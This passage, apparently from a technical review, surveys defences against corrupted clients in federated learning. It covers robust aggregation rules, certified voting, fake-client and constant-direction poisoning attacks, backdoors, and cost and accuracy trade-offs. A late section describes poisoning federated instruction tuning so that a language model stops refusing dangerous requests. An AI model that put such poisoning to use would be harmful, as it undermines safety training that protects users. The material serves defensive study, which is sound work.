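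If the server weights the median by how much data each client has, a client with more than half of the total weight determines the median alone. This happened when Malkani weighted the skin centres by their number of images. The largest centre determined the median, and accuracy at the second-largest fell to 43%, compared with 74% under a weighted average. If the largest centre was corrupted, the server adopted its harmful updates. A server can avoid this by trimming first and applying the weights afterwards. Weighting also requires the server to trust the clients' reports of how much data they hold.

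When a large hospital turns malicious, some of the lost accuracy comes from missing data that no aggregation rule can restore. Malkani separated the two effects by also training without the hospital. With the largest skin centre corrupted, accuracy under the median fell 7.5 points because the centre's honest data were missing and another 3.8 because of the attacks. His models were all linear, so the numbers may differ for neural networks.

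### Using the history of each client

A small shift is hard to detect in one round because honest updates vary by chance. Over many rounds the chance variation cancels out, while a consistent shift doesn't. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed in 2021 that the server needs some information from earlier rounds. They proved that a method can't ensure convergence against Byzantine clients if its result stays the same when the updates are shuffled among the clients, according to *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026). The median of each round's updates, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property.

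Their remedy is momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. If gᵢ is the gradient in round t, client i sends

mᵢ(t) = β · mᵢ(t−1) + (1 − β) · gᵢ(t)

where β is a number slightly below 1. If the noise in different rounds is independent, momentum divides its standard deviation by √((1 + β)/(1 − β)), which is 4.4 for β = 0.9 and 14 for β = 0.99.

In the earlier example of Baruch and colleagues' attack, honest values averaged +0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the attacker could send −0.04, one standard deviation below the average, without standing out. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation is only 0.011, so the equivalent value is about −0.001. With β = 0.99, it is +0.006, which has the same sign as the honest average. The attacker can still send lower values, but they now stand out.

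Momentum removes only the noise in each client's own gradients, so updates from hospitals with different kinds of patients still differ after any number of rounds. It also requires clients to take part regularly, because a phone that trains once has no history to average. This makes momentum much more suitable for consortia of institutions than for phone keyboards.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

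To deal with lasting differences between clients, the server can average some updates together before it applies a robust rule. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2020, the server randomly groups clients into buckets of, say, two and applies the rule to the bucket averages. Averages of honest updates vary less than single updates, so the median ignores less of what unusual clients contribute. But a single corrupted client can corrupt its bucket's average. With 20 clients in ten buckets, five corrupted clients in different buckets control half of the median's inputs, so the breakdown point falls from one half to one quarter.

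*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which does not use random buckets. The server replaces each update with the average of the N − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results. In the example with the attacker at 10, each honest update becomes 1.075 and the attacker's becomes 3.35, the average of 10, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0. The median of the mixed values therefore equals the honest average.

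With 100 clients and f = 10, every mixed value is an average of 90 updates, so an unusual hospital still contributes to most of them. Mixing reduces κ to the order of f/N, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor, so the median's guarantee improves as the corrupted share falls instead of levelling off at 4.

However, mixing can make the result worse when the malicious update is well hidden. If the attacker sends 0.85, three of the five mixed values are 0.96 and the other two are 1.075, so the median is 0.96, which is worse than the unmixed median of 1.0. Wang and colleagues cite α < κ/(8 + 9κ) as a condition under which mixing is sure to improve a rule's guarantee. This bound is less than one ninth for any κ, so the proven benefit applies only to corrupted shares below about 11%.

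In Wang and colleagues' experiments, neighbour mixing helped well beyond that point. They trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 clients and sorted half of the data by digit, so that clients held different data. Against an attack that sent large reversed updates, robust rules with neighbour mixing remained accurate with up to nine corrupted clients. The same rules tolerated at least six corrupted clients without mixing, but failed with more than four when bucketing was used. Neighbour mixing also failed when 30% of clients were corrupted and more than 80% of the data was sorted by digit, because honest clients' nearest neighbours increasingly included corrupted ones.

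### Recent rules

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that starts from an estimate such as the median and repeatedly moves it towards the average of all updates within a certain radius. Updates outside the radius have no influence. If the attacker sends 10, their method for choosing the radius gives 0.4 around the median, and the estimate settles at 1.075. Centred clipping only limits the influence of distant updates, and Wang and colleagues prove that this leaves an error whenever honest clients differ and the distant updates pull the result in a common direction.

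The table shows the lowest accuracy that each rule reached when tested against six attacks, with half of the data sorted by digit. Huber aggregation has been proved equivalent to centred clipping.

| Rule | 5 of 20 corrupted | 7 of 20 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Radius rule | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Median | 88.1% | 57.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9% | 31.7% |
| Huber aggregation | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The 9.8% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten digits, yet Malkani recommends centred clipping as the best overall choice for hospitals. The attacks that defeated Huber aggregation used large outliers from at least a quarter of the clients, while Malkani tuned the clipping radius in advance and mostly studied a single corrupted hospital. The choice of radius probably matters a lot.

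The radius rule's advantage is also limited to conspicuous attacks. Against Baruch and colleagues' hidden shifts, with seven corrupted clients, it reached 91.5%, while Huber aggregation reached 94.3%. The rule may do worse here because it excludes honest updates. In the small example, when the attacker sends 0.85, the recipe gives a radius of only 0.2, which leaves out the honest value of 1.3, and the estimate settles at 0.96.

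Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, try to make honest updates more alike by changing what the clients share. All clients jointly train the part of the model that turns raw data into features, but each fits its own final layer and keeps it private. Two hospitals with different patients can then agree on how to read an X-ray even if they draw different conclusions from it. Under several assumptions, including a good starting point and a sufficiently small κ, they prove that the error caused by differences between honest clients disappears with enough data and rounds.

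In one test, each client kept a private final layer. Each round had 50 honest and five Byzantine clients, and the server used neighbour mixing followed by Krum or the trimmed mean. On small photos of ten kinds of object, average accuracy was 38 to 42 percentage points higher than with a single shared model, for example 89% instead of 46%. This overstates the gain in robustness, because each client held only two of the ten kinds and was tested on its own data, so a private final layer would have helped even without an attack.

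The results on handwriting are more convincing. With more honest clients, accuracy with private final layers approached the level without an attack, and stayed near 90% even with five corrupted clients and ten honest ones. The shared model's accuracy remained well below that level. On a task of predicting exam scores at 139 schools, the error fell by a more modest 3.5% to 18%.

A server with some trusted data of its own can also compute a reference update from those data and pull the clients' updates towards it, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*.

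### Certified predictions

None of these rules guarantees a correct prediction for a particular loan applicant or patient. Their guarantees concern distances between updates, and a small change in a model's parameters can still change a prediction. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), the server instead trains many models, each with a small subset of the clients, and gives each input the label that most models predict. If most subsets contain no corrupted client, a few corrupted clients can't decide the vote. But 100 clients form about 75 million subsets of five, far too many to train a model on each.

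*FLCert* (2022) includes a version that needs less computation, in which each client belongs to exactly one group. The server assigns clients to groups by applying a fixed formula to their ID numbers, and each group trains its own model by ordinary federated learning. This version resembles Hanneke and colleagues' vote over blocks of a training set, but it divides clients instead of examples.

A corrupted client can ruin its own group's model completely but has no effect on the others. At worst, it turns one vote for the winning label into a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, then f corrupted clients can't change the answer as long as

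v₁ − v₂ > 2f

If 20 groups vote 14 to 6, three corrupted clients can at most narrow the result to 11 to 9, so no three clients can change the winner. Four can force a 10–10 tie, and the outcome then depends on how the server breaks ties. If the 14 to 6 vote that the server observes already includes up to three corrupted clients, the same answer would have won had those clients been honest.

The guarantee holds for any attack during training, so simulating the rest of training in advance doesn't help the attacker with these inputs. This is consistent with Mahloujifar and colleagues' bound, which averages over the data that honest clients might draw and where the attacker succeeds when the vote is close. The guarantee takes the honest data as given and covers only inputs on which the vote isn't close.

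*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote gets right by a large enough margin to withstand f corrupted clients. The experiment used the same images of digits, with 100 clients in 20 groups. Each client held 50 images of only two digits, so there were five types of client.

With grouping by identity number, a group has five clients on average, and about six of the 20 groups have no client with a given digit. If those six all gave the same wrong answer, the vote would be 14 to 6. In the tests, certified accuracy was 89.7% with no corrupted clients and stayed above 80% with up to two and above 60% with three.

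Nakada and colleagues instead put one client of each type in every group. To find the types, the server has every client train briefly and treats clients with similar updates as one type. Certified accuracy started at 90.2% and stayed above 80% with up to five corrupted clients and above 60% with up to nine. On images of clothing, the method tolerated up to about twice as many corrupted clients as grouping by identity number, though its results varied more in some tests.

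But this improvement weakens the guarantee. The formula assumes that a corrupted client affects only its own group. If the grouping depends on the clients' updates, a corrupted client might rearrange several groups by sending a misleading update. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could influence which type the server assigns them to, but their certified figures come from groups formed without any attackers. Grouping by identity number avoids this problem and also lets the server use secure aggregation within each group, since the server never has to inspect individual updates.

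A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong, as with Hanneke and colleagues' vote. The certificate assumes an honest server. It also assumes that repeating training on the same data gives the same result, so *FLCert* fixes the random choices in advance. Finally, it doesn't protect inputs on which the groups nearly tie, which may well come from the unusual patients about whom a doctor most wants advice.

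Accuracy falls because the data is split up. In these tests, each group had about 250 images instead of 5,000. If the error in a model's parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as in Yin and colleagues' formula, each group's error is about 4.5 times that of a single model trained on all the images. Voting recovers part of the loss because the groups make different mistakes, but it can't recover much if each group lacks whole categories of data. When Nakada and colleagues grouped clients of the same type, so that each group saw only two digits, accuracy without any attack was 26.7%.

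Using more groups makes the guarantee stronger but leaves each group with less data. Even a unanimous vote of 20 groups is guaranteed to withstand only nine corrupted clients, whether the system has 100 clients or 100 million. Nine is a substantial number for a consortium of 100 banks. But a system with a million phones, 0.1% of them corrupted, would have to withstand 1,000 corrupted clients, which would require at least 2,001 groups of about 500 phones each. Every prediction would then require running 2,001 models.

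## How much harm do realistic shares of adversarial clients cause?

An attacker who wants to make the model worse overall will probably achieve little in a system with hundreds of millions of phones, as long as the server limits the length of each update. The large losses reported in the literature mostly come from experiments in which about 10% or more of the clients are corrupted. Such shares are very hard to reach on a major phone platform but easy to reach in a small system that anyone can join. Backdoors, however, can work with far fewer corrupted clients.

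Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, made the main case in 2021 that realistic shares of adversarial clients do little harm. They pointed out that researchers had assumed up to 25% corrupted clients for leading attacks and up to 50% for leading defences. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones.

### How many clients an attacker can corrupt

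Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. With a billion phones, that is 1 million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. The limits come from surveys of federated learning and expert discussions at a 2020 Google workshop, so they are informed judgements, not estimates based on counts of hijacked phones.

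The cost of corrupting phones supports a low limit on the share of adversarial clients. Buying 100,000 phones at about $25 each and removing their software restrictions would cost about $2.5 million. An attacker could also rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to hide from antivirus software and Android's abuse checks, and might need engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone with this much access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or demanding ransoms. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach more than 10% of clients, but would probably control the server too.

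This argument is convincing for ordinary criminals but weaker for a government or a rival company, which Shejwalkar and colleagues mention as a possible attacker. Either might consider $2.5 million a reasonable price for damaging a particular model.

The share also depends on how many clients the system has. The same 100,000 phones would be 10% of the clients of an app with a million users. In a consortium of 100 banks, one corrupted bank is 1% of the clients, which is 100 times the limit for model poisoning.

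Other researchers use "realistic" much more loosely. Liu and colleagues, whose BadSampler attack trains on hard but genuine examples, also say they follow production settings, but they allow up to 10% of clients to be corrupted.

### Plain averaging at realistic shares

Data from real deployments are proprietary, so Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federated learning on three public datasets:

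- **FEMNIST** contains about 670,000 images of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. They divided it among 34,000 clients, and the server picked 50 per round for 500 rounds.
- **CIFAR10** is the set of object photos mentioned earlier. They divided 50,000 of them among 1,000 clients, and the server picked 25 per round for 1,000 rounds.
- **Purchase** contains about 197,000 shopping records in 100 classes of customer. They used 5,000 clients, and the server picked 25 per round for 500 rounds.

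The table shows the model's accuracy when the server used plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, α = 0.1% | Model poisoning, α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Data poisoning did little damage, but model poisoning reduced accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system. The paper's FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent. The 10-point loss comes from the introduction, while the results section reports losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

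A bigger problem is that they report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Under plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its update by a huge number, such as 10²⁰, and a single update like this ruins the model. When α is 0.01% and the server picks 50 clients per round, it takes about 200 rounds on average before the server first picks a corrupted client. The 73.4% is therefore probably close to the accuracy the model had reached before the first attack.

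A run of 500 rounds with 50 clients per round has a 92% chance of including a corrupted client at least once, so an operator who deploys the final model would often get a useless one. An operator who tests the model after every round and keeps old copies could go back to the best copy.

Larger rounds make this worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round generally made no difference, except that picking more clients helped model poisoning attacks under plain averaging. If the server picks 5,000 phones per round, as some production systems do, about 39% of rounds will include a corrupted client even when α is only 0.01%. If corrupted clients send such updates, training with plain averaging would rarely get past the first few rounds.

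### What simple defences achieve and cost

A server can defeat these enormous updates by limiting their length. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean against data and model poisoning. When the share of adversarial clients, α, was 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any dataset. Even at 1%, the reduction stayed below one point in most settings.

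They also ran a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending harmful updates, to see whether a slow attack could succeed. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing, and norm bounding lost less than 5%.

Norm bounding did about as well as the more elaborate rules and takes much less computation. The server measures each update only once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. With 5,000 clients in a round, Multi-Krum makes about 12.5 million comparisons, and each update may contain millions of numbers. With 10% of clients corrupted, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST, although in theory it tolerates a larger corrupted share.

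The rules also differ in how much accuracy they cost when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients:

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Certified vote of many models | 74.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |
| Majority vote on the sign of each parameter's change | 35.1% |

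A company is unlikely to give up 12 points of accuracy for a certificate, or 40 points for Krum, to prevent an attack that lowers accuracy by less than one point under norm bounding.

However, norm bounding lowers accuracy even without an attack if the limit is too tight. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) trained a similar network on CIFAR10 with two limits. Without an attack, its accuracy was 83.7% with a limit of 2.0 and 78.9% with a limit of 0.5. When the attacker had hijacked 10% of the clients, accuracy fell to 10% with the looser limit, which is no better than guessing, and to 41.7% with the tighter one.

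Mozaffari and colleagues also found a weakness in using a fixed limit. As the model improves, honest updates shrink well below the limit, while the attacker keeps sending updates of the maximum length. In their test with 10% corrupted clients, the attacker's influence grew noticeably after about round 1,500 of 2,000. A server could probably reduce this problem by lowering the limit as honest updates shrink.

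### Capping each client's data

The data-poisoning results above assume an attacker who gives each corrupted client far more data than an honest client has. Each corrupted client trained on 20,000 mislabelled examples for FEMNIST and Purchase and 50,000 for CIFAR10, while an honest client had about 20 examples for FEMNIST and 50 for CIFAR10. Shejwalkar and colleagues produced the extra data by pooling the corrupted clients' examples, adding random noise to make new ones and flipping the labels.

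A phone couldn't process that much data in the short time a round allows, so they consider 100 times the honest average a realistic maximum. Within that limit, data poisoning had a negligible effect under the robust rules. Under plain averaging, the effect depended on the dataset. For FEMNIST and CIFAR10, they call the effect negligible even at 1,000 times the honest average, if at most 1% of clients are corrupted. This seems to conflict with the 2-point loss on FEMNIST in the table, which apparently came from the same amount of data and a smaller share of corrupted clients.

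They recommend that the server cap how much data each client may use. A cap matters even more if the server weights clients by how many examples they hold. For example, if 49 honest clients have 20 examples each and one corrupted client has 20,000, the corrupted client has 95% of the total weight. With a cap of 100 examples per client, it would have about 9%.

The cap stops only data poisoning, because a client whose software the attacker controls can ignore it. The server can still cap each client's weight, but it also needs norm bounding to limit the size of each update.

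### Fake clients

All of these results assume that the attacker has to corrupt real devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider who can't keep out fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning. But they cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, so keeping them out is a constant effort even for a very large company.

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, wrote a direct reply. They note that the software for imitating Android phones is free, gives the attacker full control over each fake and removes the need to hide from a phone's antivirus program. The fakes have no real data, but the server sends them the current model, and for this attack that is enough. The attacker picks a random, useless model w′ and has every fake client send

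Δ′ = λ(w′ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the current model and λ is a large number, a million in most of the tests. Every round therefore pulls the shared model towards the same useless one.

Cao and Gong used 1,000 genuine clients, all of which took part in every round unless stated otherwise. They give the number of fake clients as a percentage of the genuine ones, so their "10%" means 100 fakes and a corrupted share α of 9.1%. Under plain averaging, ten fakes reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. Under the trimmed mean, 100 fakes lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32%, and 250 fakes (α = 20%) lowered it by 49%. Sending random noise or reversing the previous round's change lowered accuracy by at most 4% with 100 fakes.

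The attack also reduced accuracy when norm bounding was combined with the trimmed mean. On images of clothing, the model was 85% accurate without an attack or a limit on update length. With 100 fake clients, the best accuracy at any limit was 68%. Looser limits let more of the attack through, while tighter ones removed too much of the honest updates.

Cao and Gong also dispute the claim that plain averaging is robust when only a few genuine clients are corrupted. The server might pick a corrupted client near the end of training, too late to repair the damage. They argue that a security claim must cover this case even if it is unlikely. At the scale of a phone keyboard, it is not unlikely, given the 39% figure above.

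Like PoisonedFL, their attack on the robust rules is less of a threat to the largest systems. In a system with G genuine clients, an attacker needs αG/(1 − α) fake clients to control a share α of the total. For a 10% share, that is 111 fakes if there are 1,000 genuine clients and 111 million if there are a billion. A provider would probably notice if its user base grew by about a tenth.

A training run that accepts anonymous contributors has much less protection. Unless the server verifies each contributor's work or identity, an attacker can add fakes with very little computation, even when honest contributors have to do heavy computation, such as training part of a large model. The fakes in Cao and Gong's attack skip training and just subtract one model from another and multiply the result.

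### Combining fake and hijacked clients

Mozaffari and colleagues studied an attacker that runs fake clients and also hijacks a few real ones. The attacker trains an image generator on the real clients' data, gives each fake client a set of generated images and computes realistic updates from them. It then uses these updates to work out how far a harmful update can deviate without the server discarding it.

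Their cost estimate concerns devices such as traffic cameras and wi-fi routers. They assume that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in 100 runs the application the attacker wants to damage. An attacker who needs 100 real clients therefore has to buy 10,000 devices. One who needs a single real client can buy 111 and install the application on the other 110 to turn them into fake clients.

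The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on CIFAR10. In each case, 10% of all clients were corrupted, and the server picked 25 clients per round.

| Corrupted clients | Cost | Norm bounding (limit 0.5) | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 hijacked, 110 fake | $111 | 29.4 | 42.5 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
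| 5 hijacked, 106 fake | $500 | 34.1 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| 100 hijacked | $10,000 | 37.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 |

Multi-Krum easily detected fake clients that had no data. But with data from a single real client, the attacker could do most of the damage of 100 hijacked clients for about 1% of the price. This is surprising because that client had only one aeroplane picture and none from three of the ten classes.

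The generator seems essential to the attack. When the fake clients reused the original pictures from five hijacked clients instead of generated ones, Multi-Krum lost only 6.5 points. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that the resulting updates were too similar, so the attacker learned less about how honest updates vary.

The dataset also matters a great deal. On FEMNIST, with 3,400 genuine clients and median aggregation, a 10% share of fake clients lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, and adding the data of four hijacked clients increased the drop to 4.7 points. Recognizing handwritten characters is a fairly easy task, so a model can probably tolerate more interference.

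These results fit the earlier ones from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who also used 1,000 clients for CIFAR10, picked 25 per round and reported the best accuracy of any round. The main difference is the share of corrupted clients. At 1%, about 78% of rounds contain no corrupted client, and honest clients can repair the damage from the other rounds. At 10%, only 7% of rounds contain none, and the average round has 2.5. The harm was already considerable at 5%, where fake clients cut the median's accuracy by 12 points and hijacked clients cut it by 28.

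### Attacks that build up over many rounds

Shejwalkar and colleagues could test only the attacks that existed in 2021. PoisonedFL, the constant-direction attack that Xie and colleagues published later, does much more damage. With α at 16.7%, it raised the error rate on handwritten digits under Multi-Krum from 2% to 75%, while Cao and Gong's attack raised it only to 3%. The most successful defence was a filter called FLAME on the Purchase data, and even there the error rate rose from 12% to 28%.

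PoisonedFL wasn't the most damaging attack in every test. Under the trimmed mean on the Purchase dataset, it produced an error rate of 54%, compared with 70% for the older attack by Fang and colleagues. But in this comparison, the older attack was given every genuine client's update and the server's aggregation rule, and PoisonedFL was given neither.

All three studies used Multi-Krum on CIFAR10, so their results are roughly comparable:

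| Study | Corrupted share | Attack | Accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1% | Several, strongest result | 86% and about 85% or more |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | 10% | Fakes without data | 83% and 82% |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | 10% | Fakes with one client's data | 83% and 48% |
| Xie and colleagues | 16.7% | PoisonedFL | 65% and 10% |

Xie and colleagues trained a different network and measured the final model instead of the best one, which makes their attack look somewhat stronger by comparison. They also tried fewer fake clients, down to 1% of the number of genuine clients, and the attack weakened as the number fell. Even their smallest share is 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

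If norm bounding limits each update to length C and the corrupted share α is 0.1%, corrupted clients that push steadily in one direction can move the model by roughly 0.001C per round on average, or about 5C over 5,000 rounds. A single honest update early in training can be as long as C, so 5C is not negligible, but the honest clients also have 5,000 rounds to push back. The loss of less than 5% in the 5,000-round test is consistent with this estimate, though that test used older attacks. At α = 0.01%, the total would be about 0.5C.

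### Backdoors at small shares

The reassuring results concern attacks meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. These attacks have to outweigh the honest clients on tasks they train on in every round. A backdoor affects inputs that honest clients rarely have, so their updates counteract it much less.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that flipping labels can plant a backdoor even in systems with the best defences available at the time, whereas the same method hardly affects overall accuracy in a system without any defence. They also cite work by Bhagoji and colleagues in which a single attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen input every time.

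The closest comparison is Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor in a word predictor, which needed 0.01% of clients, or roughly eight Reddit users. That is exactly the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. Data poisoning needed at least five times the limit they set for data poisoning.

With a limit on update length (norm bounding), the attacker needed at least 5% of the clients in a round. Yoo and Kwak's rare-word backdoors partly survived such limits, but they are also a form of model poisoning, and the tests used shares of adversarial clients 50 to 100 times the largest realistic share. Norm bounding therefore seems worthwhile against backdoors too, although the margin of safety is smaller than for attacks on overall accuracy.

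### Consortia of institutions

Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated 50 institutions, such as banks, that each hold data from many customers. Some customers were dishonest and supplied up to 100 times as much data as an average customer, all of it mislabelled. At 100 times the average, 0.1% of customers would supply about 9% of all the data. The attack had almost no effect under plain averaging, whether the dishonest customers were spread evenly or concentrated at a few institutions.

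This result covers dishonest customers but not a dishonest bank. Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test model poisoning by institutions because they consider it impractical. The members of a consortium have signed contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk prosecution. Hackers who break into large companies typically copy data quickly, whereas this attack requires them to change the company's software and remain undetected throughout training.

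Those are good reasons to expect such attacks to be rare, but they don't limit the damage if one happens. In a group of four hospitals, one corrupted member is a quarter of all clients, and Malkani's experiment showed that such a member can seriously harm another. A consortium therefore depends mainly on its members being trustworthy and much less on the statistics that protect a system with a billion phones.

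### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Companies can also use federated learning to adapt an already trained language model. In instruction tuning, each client trains the model on examples of requests and good answers. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an attack in which corrupted clients run the normal training program on examples that violate the model's safety principles. The server averages their updates with the honest ones, and the resulting model may then answer dangerous requests that it would previously have refused.

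This is data poisoning, so the attacker doesn't have to break into any software. It resembles a backdoor more than an attack on overall accuracy, because it changes the model's behaviour on a narrow set of requests. Honest clients who train the model on, say, customer service have few examples of dangerous requests, so their updates may do little to restore the refusals. A provider that tested the model only on ordinary requests could miss the change. The small losses in accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues found for data poisoning on images and shopping records are therefore weak evidence that this attack would fail.

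In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied model poisoning of two openly available language models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, using the text datasets AG News and Yahoo! Answers. The clients use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of additional parameters. Corrupted clients can send any values for these parameters, but they stay close to the current shared ones to avoid detection.

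Their defence looks for updates that don't fit with the rest, using relationships among whole groups of updates and saved versions from earlier rounds. Compared with existing defences, it improved accuracy by only 1.2%, but it reduced semantic entropy by 44% and perplexity by 13%. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the meaning of its answer, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text.

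These figures compare one defence with others, so they don't show how much the attack harms an undefended model. They do suggest that accuracy is a poor way to judge attacks on language models, since two defences with nearly the same accuracy can leave the model with very different levels of uncertainty. The 2024 work on instruction tuning had already proposed both an attack by malicious clients and a defence against it, so Li and colleagues' claim that nobody had specifically addressed Byzantine clients in federated language models before is true only in a narrow sense.

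## Would collecting more data help?

More data limits the damage corrupted clients can do, but how much it helps depends on where it comes from. If 10% of clients are corrupted and new clients are no more honest than existing ones, recruiting more clients soon stops helping. Collecting more examples from each client keeps helping as long as honest clients hold similar data. Recruiting only honest clients works even better against attacks on overall accuracy, but experiments with language models suggest it may do little against backdoors. When most clients are corrupted, the server needs a small trusted dataset.

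### More clients or more examples per client

To get below the error floors for pooled data, Konstantinov and colleagues compare the clients in pairs. Their method looks for the hypothesis whose error rates on the two clients' datasets differ most, and calls that difference the discrepancy of the pair:

d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = max over h of |errorᵢ(h) − errorⱼ(h)|

The server trusts a client if its discrepancy from at least half of the other clients is below a threshold. It then trains in the ordinary way on the merged data of all trusted clients.

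In the earlier example, rare loan applicants make up 11% of the total and always repay. At an honest bank, the hypothesis that rare applicants default is wrong on about 11% of examples. At a corrupted bank that has reversed their labels, it is never wrong, so the two banks differ by about 11 percentage points. Two honest banks with 1,000 examples each typically differ by only about one point, so the corrupted bank stands out. With ten examples each, chance alone would make honest banks differ by about ten points, and the filter couldn't tell them apart from the corrupted one.

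A corrupted client can still pass the filter by distorting its data no more than chance would, which is on the order of 1/√n. If a share α of the clients do this, they distort the merged data by about α/√n. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the model's error exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most the order of

1/√((1−α)Nn) + α/√n

The first term is the ordinary chance error from training on all the honest examples. The table gives both terms without constants or logarithmic factors.

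| System | Chance error | Attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clients with 100 examples each, α = 10% | 0.0105 | 0.0100 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 clients, α still 10% | 0.0033 | 0.0100 | 0.013 |
| 100 clients with 1,000 examples each, α = 10% | 0.0033 | 0.0032 | 0.0065 |
| 900 honest clients added, so that α = 1% | 0.0032 | 0.0010 | 0.0042 |

The last three systems all have 100,000 examples, but increasing the data per client tenfold reduces the sum twice as much as increasing the number of clients tenfold. Even with unlimited clients, the sum would still be 0.010 if α remained 10%.

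The two terms are about equal when there are 1/α² clients. This threshold is 100 clients at α = 10%, but 100 million at α = 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones. Below the threshold, chance error is larger than the error from the attack, and recruiting more clients helps almost as much as it would without an attack.

These numbers are useful only for comparison, because the formula omits large constants. With the constants included, the first system's excess error is guaranteed, at 95% confidence, to be at most 48 percentage points plus terms for the model's complexity. Each client would need about 9,000 examples to bring the 48 points down to five.

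Honest clients can still gain from working together. A client that trained alone on 100 examples would have an error on the order of 0.1, about five times the sum for the first system. Going by its constants, the theorem guarantees this advantage only while fewer than about a third of the clients are corrupted. The server doesn't need to know α to run the filter. If nobody attacks, the guarantee improves at the usual rate for honest data.

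The term α/√n assumes that the adversary chooses its clients before it sees any data. If it chooses them afterwards, the proven term rises to α^(1/4)/√n, or 0.056 in the first system. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would reduce this increase.

The filter is hardly practical. Finding the largest difference over all hypotheses can take a very long time, 100 clients form 4,950 pairs to compare, and someone has to compare data that the clients are supposed to keep private. But Yin and colleagues obtained the same formula for the trimmed mean, which a server can easily compute. Their formula limits the error in the model's parameters rather than its error rate. Near a clearly curved minimum, the loss grows with the square of the parameter error, so a parameter error of 0.021 adds only about 0.0004 to the loss.

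At α = 10%, the result for the median also requires the number of clients to be at least seven times the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For a network with a million parameters, that means well over seven million clients.

### What more clients can't fix

An adversary can still do some damage no matter how many clients join. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any learning method, there is a problem that has a perfect solution but where an adversary can cause an error of more than α/(8n) with a probability above 1 in 20.

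Some types of example are so rare that few clients have any. Suppose 0.12% of loan applicants are of such a type, and each bank has 100 records. About 11% of honest banks then have at least one such applicant in their data. If 10% of all banks are corrupted and report the opposite outcome, the banks reporting on this type are split about evenly, and adding more banks in the same proportions doesn't change that. With 1,000 records each, about 70% of honest banks would have seen the type, and they would easily outvote the corrupted ones.

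This floor is far below the guarantee. Ignoring constants, with 100 examples per client and α = 10%, the floor is 0.001 and the guarantee is 0.010, and the ratio between them grows with n. The difference affects how much data a consortium should collect. To reduce the attack term to 0.001 at the same α, each client would need 100 examples if the floor were achievable and 10,000 if the guarantee were the best possible.

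The amount of noise in the data probably determines which one is closer to the truth. In the loan example, outcomes are certain, so a bank can learn everything about a type of applicant from one genuine record of that type. For noisy records, the lower bound by Yin and colleagues contains the larger term, α/√n.

### Why pooling throws the gain away

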